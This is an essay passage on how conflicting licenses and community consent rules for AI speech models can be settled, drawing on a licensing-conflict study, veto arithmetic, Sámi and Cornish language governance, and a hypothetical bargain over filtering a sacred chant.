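License terms in AI software often conflict, at least as written. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced 12,180 GitHub repositories to the 3,988 Hugging Face models that their code runs, and to 708 datasets behind those models. This produced 68,778 supply chains linking applications to models, 30,895 of which continued to a dataset. At least one license conflict appeared in 35,726 of the chains (52%).

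The researchers broke each license into up to 23 terms, such as distribution and commercial use, and recorded whether each was something a user can, cannot or must do. They counted a conflict whenever a product's license was looser than the license of something it was built on. For example, an application that allows commercial use conflicts with an underlying model that forbids it.

But the figure is a poor measure of how often two licensors want opposite things. Wang and colleagues treated a missing license as one that grants no rights, so many of the conflicts are cases where somebody forgot to add a license. In their list of the most common conflicts between applications and models, pairs with a missing license make up more than 60% of all such conflicts. Another 23% are between MIT and Apache 2.0, two permissive licenses that developers routinely combine. The researchers reported 60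 conflicts to the developers responsible, who by the time of publication had confirmed 11, rejected 9 and not answered the other 40.

Communities that write behavior rules would probably have fewer conflicts of this sort, because they care about their terms. But the conflicts they did have would be harder to fix, since adding a missing file would not resolve them.

### When the strictest rule fails

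A company with several licenses can often satisfy them all by following the strictest terms. If one community forbids voice cloning and another forbids surveillance, a model that does neither satisfies both. This works for any number of prohibitions, because the company can always comply by doing less, but a model under fifty prohibitions may do too little to be worth building.

Choosing the stricter rule fails when one group requires what another forbids. Under the test that Wang and colleagues used, a product's license must forbid whatever its components' licenses forbid and require whatever they require. If one component's license forbids an act that another's requires, no license fits the product. The association's license would forbid the model to transcribe the chant, and the neighbors' license would require it to. Neither rule is stricter, so a company that refuses to transcribe the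 chant out of caution has sided with the association.

Open release creates the same problem. Suppose the neighbors put their 35 hours of tapes under a share-alike license that requires the company to publish any model trained on them. If the association's license forbids publication, the company can't lawfully train one model on both sets of tapes.

Drafters can avoid some of these deadlocks by requiring a service from the company instead of a behavior from the model. "The model must transcribe the chant" conflicts with the association's rule, but "the company must offer subtitles for the festival" doesn't, because the company can use a second model to produce them.

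### The cost of many vetoes

The company may want one model for many languages, each with its own consent body. If 20 bodies can each veto any release, and each independently accepts a release with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With five bodies, it would be about 77%. For a 90% chance with 20 bodies, each would have to accept about 99.5% of the time.

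Real bodies don't decide independently. If they share advisers and worries, they will tend to refuse the same releases, and the chance that all 20 accept will be higher than 36%. Bargaining lowers that chance, because the last body to sign knows that the other 19 are waiting and can ask for more than its recordings are worth.

The outcome depends heavily on what a refusal does. If it blocks the whole release, the company will probably avoid communities that insist on a veto. If it removes only the refusing body's recordings, the company can expect to release a model with 19 of the 20 sets, and the refusing body still keeps its recordings out.

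### General law and a user's need

A community's rule can also conflict with freedoms that the law gives everyone. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, which led the revival of the Aboriginal language palawa kani, asked Wikipedia to take down its English article about the language. Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani* reports that Wikipedia refused, arguing that copyright can't stop people from using or discussing an entire language. According to Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017), the Centre complained that nobody had asked permission to reproduce its material.

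Wikipedia was right about the law, and no group may fairly forbid people from describing a language. Still, the Centre had reason to expect a conversation. Wikimedia Australia has since published a guide to Indigenous cultural property. Its announcement, *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms*, suggests that writers first ask who has the cultural authority to tell a story. Communities may be able to influence how careful people do things, even when they can't forbid them.

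A license cannot excuse the company from obeying a court order or a disability access law. The association's license should therefore state that such orders and laws override its terms, and require the company to report any court order it receives unless the law forbids doing so.

The deaf woman also has a good argument from custom. As an initiated adult, she is entitled to hear the chant, and she needs captions to follow it. The elders could approve her account for live captions that disappear after a few seconds and leave no transcript. Someone might borrow her phone and read the captions, but an uninitiated teenager could already overhear the chant by listening at the door.

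### Six ways to settle a conflict

| Method | Main cost | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Each body rules only on its own material | Sorting and labeling every recording | Bodies with large, distinct archives |
| A fixed order of priority | A hard argument over the order | Whoever comes first in it |
| A joint board | Staff, travel and slow decisions | Small communities, if seats are equal |
| Arbitration | Fees, and giving up control of the result | The side with the better case, or the better lawyer |
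| Separate models or modules | More training and testing, with less data for each | Groups that want opposite things |
| A vote | Resentment among the losers | The larger community, or whoever sets the agenda |

Letting each body set rules only for its own material works well for training rules, because developers can exclude a recording from one model and include it in another. It does less for output rules, because a model trained only on one group's recordings could still transcribe another group's funerals.

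A fixed order of priority takes little work to apply once the parties have agreed on it. They might put general law first, then people's safety, then secrecy, then convenience. They shouldn't give priority to whichever body signed first, because the company would then hurry to sign with the more permissive one.

The Sámi, whose homeland extends across several northern countries, have a shared body, Sámi Giellagáldu, that sets spelling and terminology for their languages. According to its annual report for 2025, the Sámi parliaments of Norway, Sweden and Finland each appoint two of its six board members, and each language has its own committee. The 300 or so speakers of Skolt Sámi therefore don't have to win a vote against more than 20,000 speakers of North Sámi.

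This takes a lot of administration. The organization has 11 permanent employees and 56 representatives, and staff had to help members from Finland and Sweden get Norwegian tax cards before the organization could pay them. The board also spent much of the year looking for stable funding. Two small communities could manage with two members each and an outside chair to break ties.

An outsider also helped in Cornwall, where speakers of revived Cornish had argued for decades over how to spell it. As Gorsedh Kernow's *Deryvas yn kever avonsyans yn dysplegyans* recounts, the rival language bodies nominated candidates for a group of eight speakers, chaired by a Norwegian linguist, Trond Trosterud. The group agreed on a common spelling after four days in a youth hostel. The speakers then had to persuade the bodies that had nominated them, and most of those bodies accepted the spelling.

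The agreement on a common Cornish spelling succeeded partly because it left room for differences. Bock and Bruch (2021) explain in *SWF Specification* that the spelling gives Middle and Late Cornish equal standing and isn't meant to replace older systems. In practice, Middle Cornish forms are more visible, and many people see Late Cornish forms as secondary. A document that grants equal status won't protect the smaller group unless someone checks how people apply it.

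Trosterud had the title of arbiter, but the language bodies could still reject the result. Binding arbitration would be more final. It would suit a factual dispute, such as which village a recording came from, better than a dispute over whether to transcribe a chant, where the arbitrator has to rule against one side. It could also easily cost more than the €5,000 a year the association has for testing.

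Separate models can give both groups what they want, as far as the technology allows. The company could host one version with the chant filter and one without, or put each community's recordings in a removable module like FlexOlmo's experts. It would have to test both versions. Someone in the association's town could also open an account for the unfiltered version, unless the company checked who its customers were.

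Whether a vote is fair depends on who gets to vote. If every speaker has a vote, the 9,000 can always outvote the 6,000, but if each council has one vote, they tie whenever they disagree. If a release needed approval from three-quarters of the 20 bodies, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time on the same assumptions as before, but an outvoted body might be the one whose ceremonies were at stake.

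A third voter would break the tie between the councils but could create a new difficulty. Suppose a club of emigrants in the capital joins the vote, and the three groups rank their options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | One hosted model | Separate models | Open release |
| Neighbors' council | Open release | One hosted model | Separate models |
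| Emigrants' club | Separate models | Open release | One hosted model |

A hosted model beats separate models by two votes to one. Separate models beat open release, and open release beats a hosted model, also by two to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. If the groups vote first between a hosted model and separate models, and then between the winner and open release, open release wins. If they start with separate models against open release, the hosted model wins. The chair can therefore decide the result by choosing the order of the votes, so the groups should vote only when there are two options, or agree on the order before anyone knows the rankings.

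### A bargain across the river

The two councils may disagree less than their rules suggest. When they meet, the elders explain that they mainly object to transcripts that name the dead. The festival version of the chant contains no names. The filter can block the verses that follow the naming formula and let the rest through without a vote.

They still disagree about open release, and the association's position on this is weak. *Māori data governance model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamareira and colleagues, 2023) calls for tribes and subtribes to have sovereignty over their own data. By that standard, the neighbors may do what they like with the 35 hours once their speakers agree, and 35 hours is probably enough speech for a usable model. The association can keep its other 365 hours out of the neighbors' model, but it can't stop the model from transcribing funerals in its own town.

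The association could offer to lend the neighbors 100 hours of everyday speech, from speakers who agreed, to make their open model more accurate. In return, the neighbors would publish the model with the filter for the names of the dead switched on. Anyone who downloaded the weights could switch the filter off, though most people who just want subtitles probably wouldn't. The elders would have to decide whether this limited protection was worth lending the recordings.
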